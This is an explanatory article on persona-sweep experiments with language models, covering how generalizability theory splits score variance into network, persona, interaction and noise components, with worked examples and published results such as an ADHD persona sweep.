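# Variance decomposition and persona sampling in persona-sweep experiments on language models

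## What a persona sweep is and what it is used to show

A persona sweep is an experiment that gives one or more language models the same tasks under many assigned characters and scores the replies. Companies run the same model as a maths tutor on one site and a companion on another, so testing the model without an assigned character may reveal little about how it behaves in those roles. Social scientists use language models to stand in for survey respondents, and they need to know how much of a simulated retiree's answer comes from the description of the retiree and how much from the model. Variance decomposition, the usual tool for this question, divides the spread of the scores among its sources.

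A network is a trained language model with one fixed set of weights (the numbers learned in training). Papers usually call it a "model", "base model" or "checkpoint". Further training changes the weights and so produces a different network. A persona is the character the network is told to be, usually through a description in the prompt. The context is everything the network receives before it replies: the persona, the wording of the instructions, the task and the conversation so far.

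### How one network answers as many characters

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains that the system then draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The model's weights stay the same throughout. If "You are a dentist" is placed at the top of the sequence, the probabilities shift towards what a dentist might plausibly say. Changing "dentist" to "basketball player" produces different probabilities from the same weights.

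Because of the random draw, one context can produce many replies. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot agrees to think of an object, answers yes-or-no questions, and then names the object. If the player regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well. Each reply is therefore one sample, and a sweep needs several to show much about how a network behaves under a persona.

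Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the network to an author and the helpful assistant to one of the many characters that author can write. On their account, the "no persona" condition in many sweeps is the developer's default persona. The comparison also gives a reason to expect some traits to survive a change of character, since an author who believes that water boils at 50°C will pass that mistake on to a fictional chemist as readily as to a fictional cook. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behavior the persona explains.

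### The steps of a sweep

The sweep in *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient example because it has all the usual parts.

The researchers chose seven language models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote three personas: a person with high, moderate or low symptoms of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each persona had three wordings meant to be equivalent, and a default condition had no persona description. The models had to narrate a workday in the first person and fill in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The researchers ran each combination of model, persona and wording 50 times, for a planned total of 3,500 conversations, of which 3,473 were usable. Repeated replies under identical conditions are called replicates. The researchers scored the results twice, once from the questionnaire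 and once from the ratings of three language models that read the narratives without seeing the persona. The number a reply receives from this scoring is its trait score.

The scores go into a table with a row for each language model and a column for each persona, and each cell holds the replicates for one pairing. The design is crossed when every model is run with every persona, which allows an analyst to compare rows and columns fairly. The table can be filled in more than one way. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built a simulated social network in which each persona ran on only one model at a time, and they rotated which model powered which group of personas over many runs.

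In the ADHD sweep, scores differed more between personas (the columns) than between networks (the rows). The average questionnaire score was 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one. Network averages ranged from 15.7 (Claude) to 22.1 (GPT OSS) under the moderate persona, and from 25.8 (Llama) to 31.3 (Gemini) under the high persona. The ranking of the networks also changed with the persona, since Llama scored above Claude under the moderate persona but below it under the high one.

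### Main effects, interaction and noise

A main effect is the difference one factor makes, averaged over everything else. An interaction is the part of a cell's average that the main effects don't account for, and noise is the variation among replicates within a cell. In the theatre, the two factors could be actor and role. An actor with a booming voice is loud in every part, which is a main effect of the actor. Hamlet hesitates whoever plays him, which is a main effect of the role. There is an interaction if a comedian is far more frightening as Macbeth than his other parts and other actors' Macbeths would suggest. Noise is the small difference between the same actor's Tuesday and Wednesday performances in the same part.

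The following table illustrates the arithmetic with invented numbers. The trait is caution, scored from 0 to 10, and each cell gives the average score of many replies.

| | Nurse | Gambler | Network average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Network B | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Persona average | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Network A averages 5, one point below the grand average of 6, and the gambler persona averages 4. If there were only the two main effects, network A would score 3 as the gambler. It scores 2, so the interaction is −1. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) defines the same quantity for people in different situations as the score, minus the person's average, minus the situation's average, plus the grand average. Here that is 2 − 5 − 4 + 6 = −1.

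With only one reply in each cell, an analyst could not tell whether that missing point was due to chance. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, ran one of the earlier large sweeps, with seven models and 162 personas. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so they could not measure how much the replies would vary under random sampling. They did measure sensitivity to wording, using 30 versions of "helpful assistant" as a control group. For every model and dataset, scores varied more across the real personas than across these paraphrases.

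### Three claims that a sweep may support

Researchers run sweeps to argue for quite different things, and the evidence for one claim can be poor evidence for another.

The first claim a persona sweep can support is that a trait belongs to the network, because it persists when the persona changes. Luz de Araujo and Roth found an example in a social bias test where "unknown" is the right answer to half of the questions. Under all 162 personas they tried, GPT-4 chose "unknown" too often, while two smaller networks, Zephyr and Gemma-2b, chose it too rarely. Those are traits of the networks as far as these personas go, but each persona was only a short label in a sentence of the form "You are a dentist", and a page of biography might have changed the answers more.

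Someone may instead claim that the trait belongs to the persona, because it follows the persona from network to network. The same sweep also provides support for this. On a test of common misconceptions, the persona "person of atheism belief" was among the ten most accurate in all seven networks. Other regularities were looser. Luz de Araujo and Roth called a ranking consistent when its average Kendall's τ reached 0.5. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a value of 0.5 means, ignoring ties, that one pair in four is in opposite orders.

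A reply that fits the persona is weaker evidence for this claim than it looks, because the network might have behaved that way without the persona. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ANIMASK* by having six networks play the characters of 40 stories. At 3,846 points where a character faced a consequential choice, they replayed the choice with the personality removed, keeping only the character's name, location and memories. On about three choices in four, the network's default action was already compatible with the persona. The persona demonstrably changed the outcome on fewer than one choice in five, far less often than the finished stories alone would suggest.

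The third claim is that the trait belongs to the combination of persona and network, and that neither the persona's average across networks nor the network's average across personas predicts it. In the social-bias test, the share of "unknown" answers, a sign of caution, differed between the extreme personas by 46 percentage points for GPT-3.5 but by only 9 for GPT-4.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested the combination claim more strictly, by prediction. They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how far the network's preference between two answers shifted. They did this before and after further training, for seven pairs of small open networks, and fitted a multiplier to each attribute for how much the training had strengthened or weakened its effect. In one pair, OLMo-3,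 these multipliers clearly improved predictions on new questions. When the multipliers were taken from another pair and rescaled by one overall factor, they predicted worse than a single multiplier for all attributes in 40 of 42 transfers, significantly so in 29. Zhou and colleagues conclude that persona effects can be "predictable without being portable". A more flexible transfer method removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit, so the study did not find a portable pattern, but it does not prove that none exists.

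### What one network cannot show, and what variance leaves out

Many studies use a single model. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, built seventeen characters on one model with identical tools and memory, so only their descriptions differed. All seventeen answered the factual questions correctly, but their tone and humor varied sharply. When a user asked about a coworker who kept taking credit for the user's work, a skeptical character and an earnest one both recommended a calm, direct conversation in nearly the same words. The skeptic also advised documenting the evidence before going to a manager.

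Since only the description changed, the extra advice came from the description, or from chance if nobody repeated the question. The design cannot explain the advice shared across descriptions, which may be a habit of this particular network, a habit of every current network, or what any sensible adviser would say. To call a trait peculiar to one network, a researcher needs to show that other networks lack it. Roytburg and Ippolito make a related criticism of simulated societies in which every agent runs on the same model, because differences between models cannot appear there.

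When a sweep covers several networks, a trait can be strong in all of them and still produce no variance between them. Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean, so it measures how much scores differ, not how high they are. Suppose ten networks each refuse a certain request 90% of the time, whatever the persona. The variance between networks is zero, so a decomposition will attribute 0% of the spread to the network, even though all ten tend to refuse. For a safety evaluator, a fault that all networks share may be the one that matters most.

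The stories in *ANIMASK* come close to this situation. With all six networks, which came from different providers, the replayed stories drifted towards flatter, cooler plots that left their tensions unresolved. Comparing the networks with each other would have shown little of this drift. Zhang and colleagues could see it because they compared the replayed stories with the human author's own continuation.

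The same confusion can affect the scoring. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested how eight networks respond to users who grow emotionally attached to a chatbot, and had two language models grade the 800 conversations. The rank correlation between the two graders was 0.80 across all conversations but averaged 0.47 within a single network. Claude Haiku had one of the lowest correlations, although the two graders' scores differed least on it, because its scores varied so little that there was little to rank.

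### Personas for the model and personas for the user

*CoMPASS* tests eight language models and uses a separate one to play the user. The simulated user has one of four personas, including a 22-year-old computer-science student and a recently widowed 58-year-old retiree. A persona effect in such a study means that a tested model treats the widower differently from the student. It does not show how the tested model behaves when told to be a widower.

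Papers use "persona" both for a character the model plays and for a profile of the user it serves. The survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) calls the first role-playing and the second personalization. Some cases mix the two. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), the model under test plays a user, such as a vegan, while a scripted assistant keeps suggesting salmon, so the persona belongs to the model even though the character is a user. Before comparing the persona's share of the variance in two papers, a reader should check whether the model under test played the persona or served a user who had it.

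Published shares of variance differ widely, even among sweeps that give the persona to the network. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues attribute 92.3% of the variance in questionnaire scores to the persona and 0.3% to the network. Roytburg and Ippolito counted the comments each post attracted in simulations with four networks. They attribute 31.7% of the variance to the network and 5.6% to the persona.

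## How the variance is split into network, persona, interaction and noise

Percentages like these are hard to interpret without knowing what the analyst counted as signal and what as error, and whether the total variance is that of single replies or of averages. The terms for describing these choices come from educational testing, where a pupil's mark depends on the pupil, the essay topic and the marker.

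Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972) set out generalizability theory in their book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Classical test theory, the older approach, treats a score as a true score plus a single error term. Generalizability theory splits that error by source, using methods from the analysis of variance, so a researcher can see which source is worth spending money to reduce.

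### What a sweep measures, and over which conditions

The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to tell apart. In a school test that is the pupil, and in a persona sweep it is usually the network. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which applies the theory to leaderboards for AI agents, treats choosing this object as the crucial first step, because a difference that is signal for one object can be error for another.

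A facet is a set of similar conditions under which the measurement could have taken place. The personas in a sweep form a facet, since the researcher could have picked other personas and still claimed to measure the same trait. Wordings and tasks are facets for the same reason. The researcher wants to find the differences between networks, so the networks are not a facet.

The universe of admissible observations contains every condition the researcher would accept, and Brennan (1992), in the teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, stresses that this choice is the researcher's. In his example of a writing test, one investigator accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, while another cares about ratings by high-school teachers and may have little use for the first investigator's results. In a persona sweep, one researcher might admit any occupation and another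 only the roles that a company deploys. Both universes are legitimate, and the same network can have a different average in each.

That average is the network's universe score, which can't be observed directly because the universe is too large. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in their review *Generalizability Theory*, quote Cronbach and colleagues' description of the ideal as "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". Researchers have only a sample of those observations, so they use its average as if it were the universe score. In this theory, reliability is how accurately the sample average estimates the universe score.

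Cronbach and colleagues distinguish two kinds of study. A generalizability study, or G study, estimates how much variance each source contributes. A decision study, or D study, uses those estimates to calculate how accurate a particular measurement would be, such as one with 20 personas and a single reply from each. The D study can have a different design from the G study and can apply to a narrower universe.

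### The statistical model

For a sweep with one task and one wording, the statistical model of a single reply is:

score = grand mean + network effect + persona effect + interaction + reply noise

The terms have the same meanings as in the table of the nurse and the gambler, except that the averages now cover the whole population of networks and the whole universe of personas. The network effect is therefore the network's universe score minus the grand mean, and reply noise is the difference between one reply's score and its cell's long-run average.

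If the effects are uncorrelated, their variances add up. Writing V for variance:

V(score) = V(network) + V(persona) + V(interaction) + V(noise)

These four terms are the variance components. V(network) is the variance of universe scores across the population of networks, and V(persona) is the corresponding variance for personas. Brennan interprets an interaction component, roughly, as the extent to which the ranking of the objects, here the networks, changes from one condition to another. This is approximate because an interaction can also change the gaps between networks without changing their order.

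The total on the left of the equation is the variance of a single reply when the network and persona are both drawn at random. Differences between networks can account for a small share of that total even when each network's average over many replies is very reliable. Yes/no scores fit the additive equation less well than ratings do, partly because their noise depends on the probability of a "yes".

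### From mean squares to components

The variance of the network averages tends to overestimate V(network), because averages from a finite sweep contain error that spreads them out. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, shows the same inflation in estimates of ability, where noisy estimates lie further apart than the true abilities. An analyst can correct for this by calculating the expected inflation and subtracting it from the variance of the averages.

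Take a balanced sweep, with n networks, p personas and r replies in every cell. A network's average contains five things: the grand mean, the network's own effect, the average of the p persona effects, the average of its p interactions, and the average noise of its p × r replies. The grand mean is the same for every network. So is the average persona effect, because all the networks met the same personas. Neither adds anything to the spread between networks. Averaging p independent interactions divides their variance by p, and averaging p × r replies divides the noise variance by p × r. In expectation, then, the variance between network averages is:

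V(network) + V(interaction)/p + V(noise)/(p × r)

The mean square for networks is the variance between network averages multiplied by p × r, the number of replies in each average. Its expected value is therefore p × r × V(network) + r × V(interaction) + V(noise). The same reasoning applies to personas, except that each persona average covers n × r replies.

To get the interaction mean square, the analyst first calculates what the two main effects leave over in each cell, as for network A's gambler. The analyst then squares these leftovers, sums the squares, multiplies by r and divides by (n − 1)(p − 1). The within-cell mean square is the variance of the replies within each cell, pooled over cells.

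| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Network | n − 1 | V(noise) + r × V(interaction) + p × r × V(network) |
| Persona | p − 1 | V(noise) + r × V(interaction) + n × r × V(persona) |
| Interaction | (n − 1)(p − 1) | V(noise) + r × V(interaction) |
| Replies within cells | n × p × (r − 1) | V(noise) |

Each line contains everything in the interaction line plus one new term, apart from the last, which contains noise alone. Setting the observed mean squares (MS) equal to their expected values and solving from the bottom gives the estimators:

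- V(noise) = MS(within)
- V(interaction) = [MS(interaction) − MS(within)] / r
- V(network) = [MS(network) − MS(interaction)] / (p × r)
- V(persona) = [MS(persona) − MS(interaction)] / (n × r)

Statisticians call this the method of moments. Likelihood-based software usually gives very similar answers on a balanced table (*An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education), unless one of the estimates above is negative.

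### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher scores replies from 0 to 100 for deference to the user. Three networks (N1 to N3) each play four personas (P1 to P4). Each cell of the table shows the average score of five replies from one network playing one persona, and the pooled variance of scores within cells is 100.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Network average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
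| N1 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| N2 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| N3 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| Persona average | 70 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 60 |

The network averages are 50, 60 and 70. Their squared distances from their mean of 60 sum to 200, and dividing by two degrees of freedom gives a variance of 100. Each average comes from 20 replies, so the network mean square is 20 × 100 = 2000.

Each persona average is 10 points from 60. The squared distances sum to 400, and dividing by three gives 133.3. Each persona average is taken over 15 replies, so the persona mean square is also 15 × 133.3 = 2000.

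Most cells have no leftover. For example, N1 as P1 gives 60 − 50 − 70 + 60 = 0. But N1 is 10 points higher than expected as P2 and 10 lower as P4, while N3 is 10 lower as P2 and 10 higher as P4. The squares of these four leftovers sum to 400. Multiplying by the five replies per cell and dividing by 2 × 3 = 6 degrees of freedom gives 333.3.

| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Component | Share |
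|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 2000 | (2000 − 333.3) / 20 | 83.3 | 24% |
| Persona | 2000 | (2000 − 333.3) / 15 | 111.1 | 33% |
| Interaction | 333.3 | (333.3 − 100) / 5 | 46.7 | 14% |
| Noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 29% |

The variance components sum to 341.1. Network and persona have equal mean squares but different components, because a mean square grows with the number of replies in each average.

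The interaction in this table does not reverse any ranking, but it changes the size of the differences between the networks. All three networks score 50 as P2, so somebody who tested only P2 would conclude that they were equally deferential. As P4 they score 50, 70 and 90, which exaggerates the differences.

If the interaction mean square had been 80, below the noise, the formula would have given (80 − 100)/5 = −4. An estimated variance can be negative by chance or because the statistical model is wrong, even though a true variance cannot. Cronbach and colleagues suggest replacing a negative estimate with zero and using zero in the remaining calculations. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, does this. Shavelson and Webb warn that replacing negative estimates with zero biases the results, and they recommend Bayesian methods,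 which rule out negative variances from the start.

The estimates are also much less precise than the table suggests. Shavelson and Webb's formula for their sampling variance squares each mean square in the estimator, divides it by its degrees of freedom, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by two over the square of the estimator's divisor. This gives a standard error of about 100 for the network component, which is estimated at 83.3, and about 110 for the persona component, which is estimated at 111.1. The network estimate rests on two degrees of freedom, and collecting more replies does not increase that number. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks graded by language models, has a greater imbalance, with tens of thousands of degrees of freedom for the error components and only the number of systems minus one for the system component.

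### Ranking networks and judging their level

How well this sweep measures the networks depends on whether the researcher wants to rank them or estimate each one's score.

Suppose a company wants to choose the least deferential of the three networks. All three played the same four personas, so an unusually deferential set of personas raises every average equally and doesn't change the ranking. Only the interaction and the noise can change it. With p personas and r replies per persona, the relative error variance is V(interaction)/p + V(noise)/(p × r). In the example, this is 46.7/4 + 100/20 = 11.7 + 5 = 16.7.

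The generalizability coefficient is the network component divided by itself plus the relative error:

83.3 / (83.3 + 16.7) = 0.83

The denominator, 100, is the variance of the observed network averages, so the coefficient is the share of that variance that reflects real differences between networks in universe score.

Now suppose a regulator wants to know whether a network's average deference lies below 65. Here the choice of personas matters even if it affects all networks alike, since a mild set of personas could bring a network under the threshold. The absolute error variance therefore includes V(persona)/p as well, which is 111.1/4 = 27.8, for a total of 44.4. The dependability coefficient uses this larger error:

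83.3 / (83.3 + 44.4) = 0.65

N2's average of 60 has a standard error of 6.7 points (the square root of 44.4) as an estimate of its universe score. That is too large to say with any confidence that the universe score is below 65.

Both coefficients assume that the four personas stand for a larger population. If a company will only ever deploy these four, the persona facet is fixed. The company wants to measure each network's average over exactly these personas, so the interactions become part of what it measures. The universe-score variance rises to 83.3 + 46.7/4 = 95, the only remaining error is noise at 5, and both coefficients become 0.95. In Brennan's writing test, fixing the essay topics raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88, but he adds that the investigator then has no grounds for inferring what would happen with other topics.

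The same set of scores can therefore yield 0.95 or 0.65, depending on what the researcher claims. According to Shavelson and Webb, a facet whose conditions were not randomly sampled can still be treated as random if those conditions could be exchanged for ones left out of the study. Whether a list of personas meets that test depends on how the personas were chosen.

### More personas or more replies

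A D study puts planned numbers of personas and replies into the error formulas. Suppose the researcher can collect 20 replies per network and gives each to a different persona. The relative error is then 46.7/20 + 100/20 = 7.3, and adding 111.1/20 gives an absolute error of 12.9. The coefficient based on relative error rises to 83.3/90.7 = 0.92, and the one based on absolute error rises to 83.3/96.2 = 0.87.

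| Personas | Replies per persona | Replies per network | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

The last row uses ten times as many replies as the others and still does worse than 20 personas with one reply each. Adding replies per persona reduces only the noise, whereas adding personas reduces the noise, because each one adds replies, and also averages out the interaction and persona effects. With four personas, the generalizability coefficient cannot exceed 0.88, however many replies each gives. With one reply per persona, the generalizability coefficient reaches 0.9 at 16 personas and the dependability coefficient reaches it at 28.

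*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern in real evaluations, though with facets other than personas. It compared ways of allocating a fixed number of calls on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the calls on new questions first, then on new prompt wordings once the questions ran out.

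On a safety benchmark where language models act as judges, Messing estimated that using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, with nine times as many calls. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions of each combination would cut it by a further 5%, with 120 times as many calls as the original design. The reason for preferring new conditions to repeated calls also applies to persona experiments, but the percentages do not, because judges were the largest source of variance in this benchmark.

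However, a budget counted in replies leaves out the writing and checking that a new persona may need. Another reply from an existing persona takes only one call to the network. A researcher who can produce only ten good personas may do better to collect more replies from each than to add ten carelessly written ones.

### Why the G study needs replicates

A researcher who had run only the design with 20 personas and one reply each could not have produced the table of components, even though that design seems the most efficient, because one reply per cell leaves no variation within cells to measure. The interaction mean square then has the expected value V(interaction) + V(noise), which is 146.7 in the example, and no calculation on the scores can separate the two.

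Such data could arise because each network reacts to each persona in its own way and would give the same score every time, or because the networks have no particular reactions and the leftover variation is pure chance. In Stanford AIMS Lab's simulation, ignoring this problem badly inflates the estimated interaction when there is one trial per cell, and the estimate approaches the true value only as the number of trials per cell grows.

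NCME's slides present this as a case of "the problem of one", in which a design has only one condition of some facet, so effects cannot be separated. The essay-scoring study had this problem even with 14,400 scores, because it collected only one observation for each combination of person, task, text encoder and scoring method. It therefore had to treat the highest-order interaction as part of the error.

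For some plans the sum is all that the researcher needs. If every persona will give one reply, the relative error is 146.7/20 = 7.3 however the 146.7 divides, and the coefficient is 0.92. For the plan with four personas and five replies each, the division matters a great deal:

- If the 146.7 is all interaction, the error is 146.7/4 = 36.7 and the coefficient is 0.69.
- If it is all noise, the error is 146.7/20 = 7.3 and the coefficient is 0.92.
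- With the actual division of 46.7 and 100, the coefficient is 0.83.

A sensible design is therefore a small pilot with replicates, to separate the variance components, followed by a main sweep that uses many personas and collects one reply for each combination of network and persona. The main sweep will support claims about networks and about personas, but not the claim that a trait belongs to a particular combination, because each combination has only one reply, which may be a fluke.

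Two replies per cell are enough in principle, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three. The replies must be separate random draws, because Messing cautions that greedy decoding hides the variety that sampling would show.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), which tests how well language models can stand in for individual human respondents, partly solves this problem. In human answers from a single occasion, a person's particular reaction to a question (the interaction) is mixed with noise from that occasion. The study measures how much of this combined variance a language model's predictions can explain. Under its assumptions, the predictions are unrelated to the noise, so any variance they explain must come from the interaction. This gives a lower bound on the interaction variance, but if the model predicts poorly, the bound is far below the true value.

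### Tasks and wording as further facets

Real sweeps use several tasks, and carefully designed ones also use several wordings. If every network is tested with every combination of persona, task and wording, the statistical model has 15 components besides reply noise.

| Components | That involve the network | That do not |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects | network | persona, task, wording |
| Two-way interactions | network × persona, network × task, network × wording | persona × task, persona × wording, task × wording |
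| Three-way interactions | network × persona × task, network × persona × wording, network × task × wording | persona × task × wording |
| Four-way interaction | network × persona × task × wording | |

The network's main effect is still the signal. The noise and the seven interactions that involve the network make up the relative error, because they can change the ranking. The absolute error also includes the seven components in the right-hand column. Brennan's planning rule still applies, so each component is divided by the planned number of conditions for every facet in its name. Network × task is divided by the number of tasks, network × persona × task by the number of tasks times the number of personas, and noise by the total number of replies.

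Adding more personas therefore will not reduce a network × wording interaction. *Ask Which, Not How Good* finds a similar component in benchmarks graded by language models and calls running more test items "futile" against it. Brennan's writing test, with three topics and two raters per essay, illustrates the size of such an effect. The classical formula for lengthening a test predicts that doubling the topics will raise the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.85. The actual figure is 0.82, because extra topics don't reduce the error from raters who favor particular pupils.

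If a sweep never varies a facet, any variance from how networks react differently to it is counted as network variance, and the data can't reveal the error. Suppose the example sweep used a single wording, and 20 of the 83.3 points of network variance came from differences in how the networks react to that wording. With 20 personas and one reply each, the researcher would still report a coefficient of 0.92. If the measurement is meant to hold for other wordings, the signal is only 63.3 and the error is 20 + 7.3, so the correct coefficient is 0.70. Even an unlimited number of personas could raise it only to 0.76.

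The researcher can fix this without collecting extra replies. If she gives each of the 20 personas a different wording and uses the same pairings for all networks, the 20 points shrink to one and the coefficient becomes 0.88.

In that plan, wording is nested in persona, meaning each wording occurs with only one persona. Nesting often arises without being planned. In the ADHD sweep, for example, the second description of the low-symptom persona has no counterpart among the descriptions of the high-symptom one. An opening such as "You are" or "Act as" can go with any persona, so it allows a crossed design. When wording is nested, its main effect merges with persona × wording, and their interactions with the other factors merge in the same way, leaving 11 of the 15 components. Brennan recommends crossing everything in the G study, because a researcher can calculate the components of a nested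 plan from a crossed study but cannot recover the separate components from a nested one.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a G study of this type, with networks as the object of measurement and four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds as the two facets. Scaffolds are programs that wrap around a network and manage its prompts and tools. The interaction between network and benchmark made up about 59% of the variance, and the generalizability coefficient was 0.25. On these estimates, a design with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would reach 0.51. With at most six networks, however, the 95% interval around the 0.25 ran from 0 to 0.88. The point estimate rose to 0.58 when the analysts left out the sycophancy benchmark, and fell to zero when they restored excluded data. The study therefore gives little support to any single ranking of those networks on general safety, but it doesn't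 rule out a reliable one.

### When the persona is the object of measurement

A social scientist who simulates survey respondents may mainly want to know whether the retiree persona answers differently from the student persona, whichever network plays them. Shavelson and Webb describe a principle of symmetry, due to Cardinet and colleagues, by which any facet of a crossed design can become the object of measurement. Making personas the object instead of networks changes the roles of the variance components but not their values.

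In the example, V(persona) = 111.1 becomes the signal. The relative error is the interaction averaged over three networks plus the noise averaged over 15 replies, or 46.7/3 + 100/15 = 22.2, so the generalizability coefficient is 111.1/133.3 = 0.83. The absolute error also includes differences between networks, which add 83.3/3 = 27.8, so the dependability coefficient is 111.1/161.1 = 0.69.

The planning advice also reverses. Adding networks makes each persona's average more accurate, whereas adding personas only gives the researcher more of them to compare. Twenty networks with one reply each would raise the two coefficients to 0.94 and 0.91.

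Studies that use a single network do badly on this measure, and researchers can't detect the problem from their own data because they can't separate V(persona) from V(interaction). They can estimate only the sum, 157.8. With five replies per persona, they would calculate 157.8/(157.8 + 20) = 0.89 and conclude that the personas differ reliably, which is true for that network. If the ranking of personas is meant to hold for other networks, V(interaction) counts as error, and the reliability falls to 111.1/(111.1 + 46.7 + 20) = 0.63.

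The object of measurement can also be the pairing of a network with a persona. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* observes that the fit between a network and its scaffold is signal to somebody choosing a system to deploy, and error to somebody ranking networks in general. Likewise, the 46.7 points of interaction are signal to a company choosing one combination of network and persona, though they count as error for anyone ranking the networks or the personas. For that company, the network, persona and interaction components add up to 241.1 points of signal. With five replies per cell, the noise is 100/5 = 20, and the coefficient is 241.1/(241.1 + 20) = 0.92.

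## The view that the assigned persona explains most of the behavior

If a description in the prompt largely determines how a network behaves, V(persona) should be large in a sweep, and V(network) and V(interaction) should be small. The ADHD sweep's results are close to this pattern, and there are theoretical reasons to expect it.

### Why behavior might follow the persona

Shanahan and colleagues argue that when a text opens with a description of a character, the most plausible continuation for a well-trained network is what readers would expect from someone who fits the description. Those expectations come from novels, biographies, interviews and other public writing. Developers train on overlapping collections of that writing, so two capable networks should portray the same character, such as a forgetful accountant, in similar ways. Shanahan and colleagues also deny that a network has an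 authentic voice underneath its roles, and describe its behavior as "role-play all the way down".

Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a network on sentences saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to reply as Pangolin, the network answered in German, although its training had included no examples of such replies. Marks and colleagues also point to patterns of internal activity that appear when a network processes text about, for example, sarcastic people. When researchers strengthened such a pattern, the assistant became sarcastic too, which suggests that networks produce the assistant and the characters in their training text by the same means.

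This view allows for some differences between networks. According to Marks and colleagues, the character shapes the aim of a reply, and the network's ability limits how well the reply achieves it. Networks should therefore differ most on tasks that strain their abilities, and little when the task is to describe a distracted day at work.

### The evidence from the ADHD sweep

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues based their personas on the official diagnostic criteria for ADHD and used three wordings. The first conveyed severity through adverbs such as "frequently" and "sometimes", the second rated each symptom out of 7, and the third rephrased and reordered the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the workday narratives on the observer's version of the questionnaire. Their ratings agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement).

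Language models could agree because they share biases, so five psychologists rated 20 of the narratives without knowing the personas. The agreement between their average ratings and the models' was 0.95, although with so few narratives the 95% interval ran from 0.57 to 0.99. Across the whole sweep, the average rating was 0.35 for the low persona, 15.6 for the moderate and 20.0 for the high.

A second experiment ran 1,370 longer conversations, in which a simulated partner asked simple, neutral questions for 18 turns. The networks filled in the questionnaire at turns 6, 12 and 18, and the judges rated what they had written so far. The persona took most of the variance in both experiments:

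| Source | Questionnaire, single turn | Ratings, single turn | Questionnaire, 18 turns | Ratings, 18 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% | 90.8% | 80.3% |
| Network | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Wording | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Conversation | – | – | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Turn | – | – | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Residual | 6.8% | 7.2% | 2.6% | 6.9% |

The judges' ratings are better evidence than the questionnaire. A network whose prompt describes it as regularly making careless mistakes can answer questions about attention by more or less repeating the description, but it has to work the symptoms into a story to get a high rating. The two measures can also differ widely. In the default condition, which had no persona description, the networks' questionnaire scores averaged 14.7 out of 36, while the judges' ratings of their narratives averaged only 2.2.

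The default condition also gives the persona view some less obvious support. Network averages on the questionnaire ranged from 7.9 for DeepSeek to 17.9 for Claude, a wider range than under any assigned persona. If the default is each developer's own character, as Marks and colleagues hold, then the networks differed most when they were playing different characters and differed less when they were all playing the same one.

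In the longer conversations, the average rating of the high persona fell from 17.5 at turn 6 to 14.0 at turn 18, and that of the moderate persona fell from 13.2 to 10.8. The questionnaire scores barely changed. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have drifted to topics where symptoms were less likely to appear, that the neutral partner did little to provoke them, or that the judges may treat longer texts differently. Agreement between the judges also dropped, from 0.83 to 0.69.

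The role-play account can accommodate this decline because, as Shanahan and colleagues point out, a description in the prompt is short and the conversation extends or overwrites it as it goes on. The account is harder to reconcile with the differences between networks. Claude's high persona lost only 1.6 points, while GPT 5.1's lost 5.5, so the gap widened from 2.8 points to 6.7.

### What the 92.3% measures

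If an engineer sets seven makes of oven to 50, 150 and 250 degrees and measures the temperature inside, the dial setting will explain nearly all of the variance in temperature. This shows that the dials work, but not whether the ovens use the same amount of electricity. One make could also still run well below 150 degrees at the middle setting.

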